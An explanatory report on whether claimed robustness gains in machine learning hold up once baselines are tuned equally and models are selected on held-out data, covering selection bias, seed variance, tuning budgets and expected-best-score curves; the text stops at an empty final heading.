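# Whether reported robustness gains in machine learning survive tuned baselines and held-out validation

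## What a robustness gain is and what can inflate it

A machine learning model is robust to the extent that it keeps working on data harder than its training data. The harder data may come from a hospital that supplied none of the training examples, from a small group of patients for whom the model makes errors more often, or from an attacker who has altered the inputs. Papers on robustness usually propose a new training method and compare it with an older or simpler one, the baseline. A robustness gain is how much better the new method scores than the baseline on the harder data.

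Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, put this into symbols for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scored each model on a standard test set (accuracy acc₁) and on a shifted test set that other people had collected in another way (accuracy acc₂). If f is the original model and f′ the same model with a robustness method added, the gain is

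τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

They called τ relative robustness. Most papers report this number, usually without the name, and it has a weakness. Suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model wins by a point on the harder data, but it lost 14 points on the way there and the first lost only five. Its extra point may simply reflect a better classifier all round. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second quantity, effective robustness:

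ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. They estimated β by fitting a line through 78 ordinary models. The two measures can disagree badly. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average ρ of 6.7 points, while the average τ for one common network was −8.5. Taori and colleagues wanted a useful method to be positive on both.

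### The main kinds

What counts as harder data depends on the field. In domain generalization, researchers train a model on several sources and test it on a source it has never seen. The standard example is medical imaging, where a pneumonia detector built at one hospital may do worse at another because the equipment and patients differ. Other work measures worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever predefined group the model handles worst. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) recounts the case of an X-ray model for collapsed lungs that had learned to spot chest drains, which are a treatment for the condition. The model failed on patients without a drain, who most needed the diagnosis.

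Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that an attacker has changed within a stated limit, for instance by shifting each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of these inputs that the model still classifies correctly. For language models, robustness can also concern changes to the prompt, as when a model solves a word problem but fails it after the user rephrases the question. It can also concern safety behaviour, such as whether a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning, which is further training on a new and usually smaller dataset. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports more harmful answers after fine-tuning in every case it examined.

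### From one experiment to a line in a table

A small experiment in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) illustrates most of the vocabulary. It tested how well a network trained on images in three styles would do on a fourth. The images came from PACS, a dataset with the same kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

In the run that withheld the sketches, 80% of the paintings, cartoons and photographs formed the training set, from which the network learned by adjusting its internal weights. The other 20% formed the validation set, which was used only to choose among trained networks. The sketches were the test set, used to score the chosen network.

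Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The best values are not known in advance, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained a network with each of 20 random combinations, a tuning budget of 20 trials. Training also involves chance, in the starting values of any new weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Training software saves copies of the network along the way, called checkpoints, and the last one is not always the best. Model selection is the rule for picking one network from all the runs and checkpoints. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz picked the network with the highest accuracy on the validation set, and its accuracy on the sketches was its test score.

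They then hid each of the other styles in turn, averaged the four scores, and repeated the procedure three times with fresh splits, settings and starting weights. In total, they trained 240 networks to produce one entry in the published table, 85.7 ± 0.5. The 0.5 is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the value it would have with unlimited runs.

The best earlier result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz listed for PACS was 84.5, from a specialized method. They got 85.7 with empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data with no technique added for robustness. The older method was still ahead on cartoons, 79.4 to 78.0. If they had reported the same results under the name of a new algorithm, readers would have credited that algorithm with a gain of 1.2 points. They suspected that the difference came from a larger network, careful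 tuning and stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images), but they did not measure how much each contributed.

### Four sources of an apparent gain

Besides the method itself, four things can produce a reported gain: a baseline tuned less than the method, a model selected on the same data used to evaluate it, sampling noise, and other changes made at the same time.

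Unequal tuning is the most common complaint. Liao and colleagues found it repeatedly when they reviewed 107 survey papers from across machine learning. In metric learning, where networks learn to place similar items close together, the differences between the best methods became marginal once researchers equalized the tuning budgets and the networks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) started from twenty published baselines, and the source papers for ten of them still used only fixed hyperparameters. That does not prove those ten were weak, and in the same work an AI agent that could change only hyperparameters recovered a small fraction of the improvement that an unrestricted agent found. But in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), hyperparameters affected the results more than seeds did in 92% of the cases compared, or 83% with outliers removed.

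Choosing a model by its test score tends to inflate that score. A test score is the model's true accuracy plus an error that depends on which examples are in the test set, and the highest of many scores tends to include an error in the model's favor. The excess over true accuracy is selection bias. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured this effect by picking two models from each pool of 30, one by validation score and one by test score, and comparing their test scores. Over 36,000 models, the average advantage of choosing on the test set was 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and about 1 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs. On CIFAR-10, nearly half of the paired choices gave no advantage, almost always because both rules picked the same configuration. These results are fairly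 reassuring for work on ordinary accuracy.

Sampling noise comes from both the test set and training. A test set is finite, so even a fixed model's score is uncertain. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends up to one percentage point either side of the score. Training is also random, so scores vary between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 setup that averaged 94.42%, while its best seeds passed 95%. With longer training, seeds that did well on one part of the test data did hardly better than average on another part. A researcher who published the best seed would report a half-point improvement that would not recur on new data.

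A gain can also come from other changes introduced along with the method. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that papers fail to identify where their gains come from. The usual remedy is an ablation study, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes as removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring the difference. Liao and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. The algorithm PPO had outperformed its predecessor TRPO, but PPO's code also contained several unadvertised refinements, and adding those helped more than switching algorithms. PPO still outperformed TRPO when both had the refinements or neither did, so the new algorithm was a real improvement, but most of the credit it received belonged to the refinements.

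A larger network or more data can also be mistaken for a robustness method, because a model that does better on the standard test generally does better on the shifted one too. In the models that Taori and colleagues tested, architecture changes raised shifted accuracy little more than the gain in standard accuracy predicted. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that a larger training set from the same source does not change effective robustness.

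### Why robustness scores are more exposed

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together let a reader treat a test score as an estimate of a model's expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, drawn independently from the one distribution the reader cares about, and plentiful enough. Ordinary accuracy studies come close to meeting all three by randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets, but robustness studies have trouble meeting each one.

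The test distribution is unknown by design. A hospital that buys a model cannot tell the developer in advance how its scans will differ, so the developer has to choose settings using data unlike the hospital's. Fregonara's reassuring figures do not apply here, because those validation and test examples came from the same pool. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried oracle selection, which means choosing settings with data from the test distribution, and average accuracy rose by about two points. They chose settings on one part of the hidden domain and measured accuracy on another, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. A method tuned this way will look better in a table than one tuned without data from the test distribution, although no real user would have that data.

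The groups that matter are often small, and the interval of one point for 10,000 images widens to about ten points for a group of 100. Results also vary more across seeds on hard data, though how much more depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) reports PACS results over three seeds. For a ResNet-50, the standard deviation was 0.19 points on familiar styles and 1.32 on the unseen one; for ConvNeXt-small, a newer network, it was 0.09 and 0.15. The extreme case is certified robustness, which counts only inputs for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the limit. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), its standard deviation across ten seeds reached 28.8%, against 0.1% for ordinary ImageNet accuracy in earlier work. Safety scores also vary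 with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, identical fine-tuning of one small Llama model gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

Rerunning only fine-tuning, the last stage of training, may miss much of this variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well fine-tuned models generalized. The seven seeds were chosen to span good and bad outcomes, which raises that share. But many papers start from one downloaded network, so they never vary the pretraining seed.

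Domain generalization also has no agreed validation set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found papers that did not state how they had chosen their hyperparameters, so the test data may have been used to choose them. Two papers can report accuracy on the same test sketches but use different selection rules, and a reader will attribute the difference in accuracy to the algorithms. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended treating a method without a selection rule as incomplete.

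### Score, ranking and size

A claimed gain raises three separate questions: whether the new method's score is right, whether the method ranks above the baseline, and whether the gap between them is as large as the paper claims. People who argue about whether a result "holds up" often have different questions in mind.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) shows that one model's lead over another can hold up on new data even when both models' scores fall. The paper rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection procedures. Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, so the old scores were a poor guide even to very similar images. The order of the models hardly changed, but the gaps between them grew. Each point of progress on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points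 on the new one. The best CIFAR-10 model led a widely used older network by 2.5 points on the old test (98.4 to 95.9) and by 5.8 on the new one.

Rankings are more stable than scores when every model is selected by the same rule. When Fregonara and colleagues selected every model on the test set, the best model stayed the best on all five benchmarks. Mixing rules can change the ranking. On MRPC, the language model DeBERTa-v3-small scored 86.23 and RoBERTa-base 85.96 when both were selected on validation data. Selecting only RoBERTa on the test set raises its score to 87.13, which turns its deficit of 0.27 into a lead of 0.90. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, about 1.3 points, so the true order of the two models is uncertain.

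Rankings are not stable on every kind of benchmark. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, but makes an exception for language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

The size of a gain is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because it depends on the baseline as much as on the method. An example from software engineering, unrelated to robustness, isolates this effect. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports that the same tuned code for running language models was 10.6 times as fast as the naive starting file and 2.03 times as fast as the version that the search had actually improved on.

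## Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method

Researchers who propose a new method have more reason to work on its score than on the baseline's. They will have adjusted their own method many times before publication, but they may copy the baseline's score from an old paper or run the older method once with its default settings. Readers then mistake the difference in effort for a difference between methods.

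### Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison starts with the strongest simple baseline available. In robustness research this is often ERM, as it was on PACS. For a language model, it may be the existing model with a better prompt and no further training.

The two methods should then share everything that is not part of the claim: the network, any pretrained weights, the training data and the augmentation. In *Automating ML for Science*, an AI agent working on a benchmark of Mars images replaced the original object detector, RetinaNet, with another standard one, Faster R-CNN, and average precision rose from 16.5 to 30.4. Someone who introduced a new training technique and switched detectors at the same time could have credited the technique with nearly doubling the score.

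Each method needs its own search space, meaning the hyperparameters to vary and the range to try for each. Both methods should get the same tuning budget and the same rule for choosing the best setting on validation data. If the best setting lies at the edge of its range, a better one may lie outside it, so the range should be extended. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* when they compared two optimizers, which are rules for turning a network's errors into changes to its weights. They began with 12 settings per optimizer, added six to extend the ranges, and then added five more as a final check. The learning rates selected for both optimizers were inside the range.

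Finally, researchers should check that their own run of the baseline reproduces its published score. The team behind *Automating ML for Science* did this for twenty baselines, and fourteen came out within ordinary run-to-run variation. The other six had traceable causes:

- On a forest-carbon benchmark, the error rose from 0.571 to 0.604. The original code had chosen checkpoints on the test set, and the new run used a separate validation set cut from the training data.
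- On a DNA benchmark, the score rose from 0.515 to 0.544. The new run adjusted all of the network's weights, while the original had trained only a small set of added ones.
- On a benchmark of terraced fields, the score jumped from 57.16 to 69.87. Licensing had removed the images of five countries, which included the hardest terrain.

The terraced fields show why the check matters even when the baseline's score goes up. A new method that scored 65 on the remaining images would beat the baseline's published score by almost eight points, but it would fall almost five points short of the baseline's score on those same images.

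### Why identical settings are not equal tuning

The best training settings depend on the method, yet many papers run both methods with the same learning rate, batch size and training length and call the comparison controlled. In the experiments by Akhtar and colleagues, the best learning rate for the newer optimizer, Muon, was 0.01 on all four tasks. For AdamW, the standard choice, it was 0.001 on one task and 0.0003 on the other three. Running both at one shared rate would probably have handicapped at least one of them.

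A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Let s(h) be a method's score at the shared setting h, let s* be the score at its own best setting, and let d = s* − s(h) be its shortfall. Then

s_new(h) − s_old(h) = (s*_new − s*_old) + (d_old − d_new).

The first bracket is the gain the reader wants to know. The second is an error, which is zero only if the shared setting hurts both methods equally. A shared setting usually comes from work on one of the methods, such as the new method's development or the old method's published recipe, and it favours that method.

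The error can be large enough to reverse a result. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) compared two language models of about 1.2 billion parameters. One used the standard Transformer design, with four layers that each had their own weights. The other reused a few layers many times, with a fast module that ran at every step and a slow module that ran at every third step. Han trained both on web text for 10,000 training steps and measured their loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the words that come next.

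With fixed settings and three seeds each, the Transformer had a lower loss than the hierarchical model (4.697 against 4.896). Han then searched eight combinations of learning rate and warm-up (the period over which the learning rate rises to its full value) for each model. After this search, the hierarchical model's best loss was lower than the Transformer's (4.308 against 4.543).

The search results also show why the ranking changed. At the settings closest to the fixed ones, the Transformer's loss was 0.144 worse than its best, and the hierarchical model's was 0.612 worse. That difference of 0.468 turns the hierarchical model's tuned lead of 0.235 into a deficit of 0.233, close to the 0.199 that Han had measured with three seeds. Extra seeds would not have exposed the problem, because the first comparison was already very repeatable, with a standard deviation across seeds below 0.01 for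 both models, but the two models were at unequal distances from their best settings.

This example illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about the two designs. Han describes the fixed settings as equal, but the learning rate was 0.0001 for the Transformer and about 0.00004 for the hierarchical model. The tuned comparison used one seed. The hierarchical model did best at the highest learning rate in its range, so its best rate may be higher still. Elsewhere in the same work, the same learning rate and warm-up gave that model a loss of 4.18, 0.13 better than in the search, so repeated experiments differed by more than the variation between seeds would predict. Han also compared the hierarchical model with a larger, 12-layer Transformer at only two learning rates, and acknowledges that a wider search might close the remaining gap of 0.07.

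### Re-tests in other fields

Researchers outside robustness have been retuning old baselines for years. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, ran large automated hyperparameter searches for several kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time. They found that the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, outperformed its more recent competitors. Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Most variants reached similar scores given enough tuning and restarts. The metric-learning result that Liao and colleagues recounted is from the same period, and it also found that the best methods were nearly indistinguishable when given equal budgets.

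A baseline can also be weak because researchers chose the wrong method, which hyperparameter tuning can't fix. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*. Of 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 had compared against a weak baseline, such as a slow solver when a much faster one existed.

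More recent work on physical simulation shows how much a little tuning can help. The Well is a 15-terabyte collection of simulations, from fluid mixing to exploding stars, on which researchers train networks to predict the next state of a system. Its creators published baseline scores and described them as examples produced with little compute and little or no tuning. Later papers nevertheless treated them as scores to beat. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) retuned one of these baselines, a Fourier neural operator, which represents a physical field as a sum of waves. They tried tens of settings per task and kept the original limit of 12 hours per run. They also gave the network only the current state, although the published baselines could use up to four past states.

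The retuned network had a lower error than both published neural operators on 15 of the 17 tasks. The median improvement over the published version of the same architecture was a factor of 4.6. On one fluid-mixing task the improvement was more than 75-fold, because the published networks had done over ten times worse than predicting the average. On several astrophysical tasks the error hardly changed. The best settings differed widely between tasks, with batch sizes from 1 to 64, so no single configuration would have worked well for all of them.

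Pincha and colleagues conclude only that beating the published numbers is not evidence of a better architecture. They trained each chosen configuration only once, so the smallest differences may be noise. They also left The Well's convolutional baselines untuned. Even so, these baselines had a lower error than the retuned network on several tasks, and nobody yet knows how much tuning would improve them.

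Some new optimizers still beat a tuned baseline, but by less than claimed. Researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW, often claiming that these reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimizers separately on language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The best new optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW on the smallest models and only about 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

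Akhtar and colleagues tested Muon, one of the stronger new optimizers, on two small language models and two small image classifiers. They tried 23 settings per optimizer on each task, trained the chosen ones with five seeds, and used the test set only once, after every decision was final. With equal amounts of training data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. The average reduction was 5% and 7% on the two language models and 12% and 26% on the two image tasks. The second image task used a deliberately unbalanced dataset, in which some classes had up to 100 times as many examples as others. On that task, Muon raised overall accuracy by 7.4 points but accuracy on the worst-off group by only 2.1.

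With equal training time, the better optimizer depended on the task. The Muon implementation that Akhtar and colleagues tested processed data at 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed. Muon kept its lead on images, but AdamW overtook it on language, with a 3% to 7% lower average loss over the run. Akhtar and colleagues expect faster implementations to shift this balance, and caution against extending the result to larger models. They also tuned both optimizers for progress per unit of data, not for speed.

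Muon's slower processing also makes an equal tuning budget harder to define. Both optimizers got 23 trials, but Muon's would have taken two to three times as long, so it had the larger budget in computing time. A paper should therefore state whether the methods got the same number of trials or the same computing time, since the choice can favour one of them.

### Starting models that score too low

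In 2025, many papers claimed that reinforcement learning had improved the reasoning of language models. In this training, a model attempts problems and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer. The baseline is the same model before the training. Its weights are fixed, so tuning it means choosing how to run it: the prompt format, the maximum answer length, the temperature (how random the output is), and the program that extracts the final answer from the text.

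In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting-model scores in seven popular papers of this kind with those in the models' official releases or in a standardized evaluation that Prabhu had co-authored. In most of the papers, the starting score was much too low, which enlarged the apparent gain. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the official or standardized figure for its starting model. Part of the training may only have taught models to cope with a badly chosen format or length limit, which better settings could have fixed without training.

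*Spurious Rewards* made the surprising claim that random rewards improve mathematical reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it reported gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 28.8 points from correct ones. The starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored about 49% in that paper. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reported 64.3% for the same model in a standardized evaluation, and two other papers reported 63.6% and 64.8%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from random rewards falls to about 6 points and the gain from correct rewards to about 14.

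That subtraction may understate the gain, because it mixes two evaluation set-ups. A better set-up might also have raised the trained model's score, making the true gain larger than 6 points. Chandak and colleagues could not settle this because they knew of no released copies of the trained models. Their evidence shows that the papers had not established the size of their gains, but the training may still have helped.

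Hochlehnert and colleagues could go further with models whose weights were public, because they could run the baselines and the new methods in the same set-up. They tuned the sampling settings separately for each model, after finding that temperature alone could change a model's accuracy by up to 15%. They also gave each model its proper prompt format.

Most attempts to improve the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning showed no reliable gain when retested, though noise makes modest gains hard to detect on tests as small as the AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition for school students. Open-RS1, one of the retested models, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, against 28.7% for the starting model. But DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, scored 37.0%. It also beat the starting model on the 2025 AIME (30.3% against 22.3%) and on MATH-500 (87.8% against 84.9%).

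Reinforcement learning did more for models that had no earlier training on worked solutions or instructions. Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500. The baseline was properly run, so under-measurement cannot explain this 15-point gain. However, simply using the makers' own instruction-tuned version of the same model gave a higher score, 82.9%.

Some evaluations use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. If the trained model gets more attempts than the starting model, part of its gain comes from the extra attempts. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared published results with runs that matched the attempts, prompts and dataset versions. Several well-known gaps shrank substantially or disappeared. They still consider this kind of reinforcement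 learning effective for problems with checkable answers, and they cite work in which long training produced solutions that repeated sampling of the starting model had not.

### Where tuning explains little

These cases don't show that most gains in machine learning come from tuning, and *Automating ML for Science* provides the best evidence against that conclusion. In that paper, AI agents tried to improve the best published models on scientific benchmarks. The hyperparameter-only experiment mentioned earlier covered six of these benchmarks and gave the restricted agent the same 12 hours and eight processors as the unrestricted one.

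| Benchmark | Had the source paper tuned the baseline? | Improvement with any change allowed | Improvement from hyperparameters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow in electrical grids (PFDelta) | Yes | 64.4% | 4.6% |
| Mars images (Mars-Bench) | Yes | 46.4% | 4.3% |
| Chemical mixtures (CheMixHub) | Yes | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| Dark-matter signals (TIDMAD) | No | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| DNA activity (DART-Eval) | No | 6.1% | 2.7% |
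| Astronomical events (ATAT) | Yes | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Tuning the baseline recovered nearly half of the improvement on two benchmarks and a quarter or less on the other four. Those two were the only ones of the six whose baselines had fixed hyperparameters in the source papers. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern fits the expectation that tuning helps most when a baseline has not already been tuned. Across the full set, the source papers had already tuned ten of the twenty baselines, seven with an explicit hyperparameter search and three on validation data.

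The comparison is limited because each figure in the last column comes from one experiment and the unrestricted gains vary between attempts. Three more attempts at the power-flow task gave improvements of 65%, 33% and 29%. Tuning alone would still account for only about a sixth of the smallest improvement.

The larger improvements mostly came from ordinary engineering. On the Mars images, the agent used a stronger network. On power flow, it added the quantity used for scoring to the training objective and changed the learning-rate schedule. A normal hyperparameter search wouldn't include these changes, but a competent researcher could make many of them to a baseline. A thoroughly tuned baseline can therefore still be weak if its network is out of date.

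### The cost of tuning

Researchers in small groups often object that they don't have the compute for all this. Retuning The Well, for example, with 20 settings for each of 17 tasks and up to 12 hours per run, would take as many as 4,080 hours on a high-end processor for one architecture and one seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite work suggesting that reliable benchmarking of reinforcement learning is computationally infeasible.

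Part of the objection is mistaken because equal tuning budgets don't have to be large. A group with enough compute for 40 training runs can use 20 on each method instead of 35 on its own and five on the baseline. Its own method will probably score a little lower, but the difference between the two scores will better reflect the difference between the methods.

The first few trials also tend to bring most of the benefit. Akhtar and colleagues estimated how much worse the results would be if a researcher tried only a random subset of their 23 settings. With one setting, the average loss over the run was 7.5% worse than the best available for AdamW and 13.7% worse for Muon. With five settings the gaps were 0.4% and 1.7%, and with ten they were below 0.1% and 0.7%. These figures are optimistic for a researcher starting from nothing, because the 23 settings came from ranges the team had already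 chosen and extended.

Shorter trials also save money. Akhtar and colleagues chose their settings in runs a fifth as long as the final ones. But short runs can favour settings that improve quickly at first and then level off. On The Well, seven of the 17 chosen runs were still improving at the 12-hour limit, and on one task, extending the limit to 36 hours cut the error by a further factor of 4.7. For the language models in the reinforcement-learning papers, cost is a much weaker excuse for not tuning the baseline, because tuning the starting model requires no training.

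A harder problem is that equal tuning budgets favor the older method when they are small. Researchers have used AdamW for years and know roughly which learning rates work, so its first trial already benefits from earlier tuning, while a new method's does not. The penalties for a single trial, 7.5% against 13.7%, suggest that a very small budget could make a good new method look worse than an old one. A group with a small budget can still publish a useful result if it limits the claim to that budget, for example by saying that the method beats a baseline tuned with five trials. Readers then have to include that limit when they cite the result. The Well labeled its baselines as low-compute examples, but other researchers used them as benchmarks anyway.

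## How the number of tuning trials changes the best score

The best score from many tuning trials tends to be higher than the best from a few, even when the method stays the same. A method tuned with more trials than another therefore has an advantage, and a short calculation gives the likely size of that advantage.

Suppose two groups unknowingly study the same method under different names. Each trial uses a randomly chosen setting, and the accuracies follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points. One group runs five trials and the other runs 50. The expected best of five independent draws is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 50 is 2.25 above it. The first group should therefore expect a best score of about 82.3% and the second about 84.5%. A reader comparing the two papers would see a gain of about 2.2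 points, even though the methods are identical.

| Number of trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best accuracy in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 83.7% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 84.5% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 85.5% |

The second group's model may really be better, but it is a mistake to credit the method. The extra trials may have found a better setting, and part of the model's lead may be luck in the validation data.

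Giving both groups the same number of trials removes this advantage, but their best scores can still differ by chance. If each group ran five trials, the difference between their best scores would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

### Random search

The calculation above assumes independent trials, as in random search, where the researcher draws each trial's values at random from the search space without looking at earlier results. In grid search, by contrast, the researcher tries every combination of a few preselected values. In adaptive search, which includes tuning by hand, the researcher uses earlier results to choose later settings.

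Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, argued that random search is usually more efficient than grid search because only a few hyperparameters matter much on any one dataset. Suppose only one of two hyperparameters affects the score. A three-by-three grid uses nine trials to test three values of the one that matters, while nine random trials test nine values. Researchers can't drop the unimportant hyperparameter because they don't know in advance which one it is, and it differs between datasets.

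In one set of experiments on neural networks, random search found models as good as those from grid search, or better, in a small fraction of the computing time. The experiments also compared random search with an expert's combination of manual and grid search over 32 hyperparameters. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets, better on one and worse on two.

The popular rule of thumb that 60 random trials are enough also follows from the trials' independence. Each trial has a 95% chance of missing the best 5% of the search space, so the chance that all 60 miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The probability that at least one lands there is therefore about 95%, regardless of the number of hyperparameters.

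The rule's "best 5%" is a share of the space that the researcher chose, and a setting in it may score far below the best possible. In the example above, the best 5% of settings begins at 83.3%, about two points below the expected best of 200 trials. If the ranges leave out every good learning rate, the best of 60 trials will still use a bad one. Making the ranges very wide to avoid this adds poor settings, which lowers the score needed to reach the best 5%. A comparison needs both searches to reach their best 5%, and the chance of that is only 91%. Validation scores are also noisy, so the researcher may not pick the trial that landed in the best 5%.

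### Estimating the expected best score

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) shows how to estimate the effect of the tuning budget from a single random search. Measuring it by repeating the whole search many times would take a great deal of compute.

Let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less. The best of k trials scores v or less only if all k of them do. The trials are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

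P(best of k ≤ v) = F(v)ᵏ.

The researcher doesn't know F but can estimate it from the B trials already completed, as the share of them that scored v or less. Sort the scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. The estimated probability that the best of k trials equals vᵢ is then (i/B)ᵏ − ((i−1)/B)ᵏ. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best:

E(k) = Σ vᵢ · [(i/B)ᵏ − ((i−1)/B)ᵏ].

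The expected-best curve plots this value for every k from 1 to B. It needs no training beyond the original search.

For example, suppose that five trials scored 60, 62, 65, 70 and 71, and the researcher wants the expected best of two. The probabilities are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so

E(2) = (60 + 3·62 + 5·65 + 7·70 + 9·71) / 25 = 68.0.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. The formula averages over all 25 ordered pairs of scores, and five of those pairs use the same trial twice. A pair such as 60 and 60 is really the best of one trial. Their unbiased version draws without replacement, so it uses only the ten pairs of different trials. The best score is 62 in one of those pairs, 65 in two, 70 in three and 71 in four:

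(62 + 2·65 + 3·70 + 4·71) / 10 = 68.6.

The weight on vᵢ is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 trials from the i − 1 lower ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k trials from B.

The bias can reverse a comparison. Tang and colleagues simulated searches for two document classifiers, an LSTM and a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP), using score distributions fitted to real results. With 25 trials per search, the original formula put the MLP ahead on average at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was truly better at those budgets.

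Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted that their formula was biased but defended its use because the unbiased estimate varies more from one search to the next. When k equals B, the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, so it depends on a single trial.

Dodge and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers and then drew many smaller searches of 15 to 30 trials from the results. They recommend the original formula because researchers using the unbiased one on these smaller searches would have chosen the worse classifier more often. The two papers tested different pairs of models. Both problems are worst when k, the number of trials in the search being estimated, is close to B, the number actually run. A researcher who runs 50 trials and wants the expected best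 of ten will get nearly the same answer from either formula.

### When the winner depends on the budget

Even when two methods get the same number of trials, which one wins can depend on that number. Suppose that method A has a mean score of 75 and a standard deviation of 1, and method B has a mean of 73 and a standard deviation of 3. If the expected best score is m standard deviations above the mean, with m taken from the earlier table, it is 75 + m for A and 73 + 3m for B. These are equal when m = 1, which falls between three and four trials. A is easier to tune, but B has better settings that take longer to find, so A leads by 2 points with one trial and B leads by 2.5 with 50.

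Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a convolutional neural network at sorting sentences into five levels of sentiment. They ran 50 random trials of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with up to ten trials, and the neural network was better beyond that. The network needed about 16 trials to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%.

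The same thing can happen when the budget is computing time. An earlier study had concluded that text classifiers using ELMo, a pretrained language model, did better when ELMo's weights were frozen than when they were fine-tuned. Dodge and colleagues found that this held for budgets between about six hours and a day. With ten days, fine-tuning was better, and with less than two hours, GloVe, a simpler set of word representations, was better than ELMo used either way.

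Readers can also use the curve to estimate an unreported tuning budget, by finding how many trials it takes to match the published score. Dodge and colleagues estimated that the tuning for one paper had taken about 18 days on a graphics processor, and concluded that the baselines in another had received too small a budget.

A reader who can run only a few tuning trials needs the left end of the curve, while a company that will run hundreds needs the right end. A table with one score per method shows only one point on each curve, so neither reader can tell from it whether the curves cross.

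### Confidence bands for the curves

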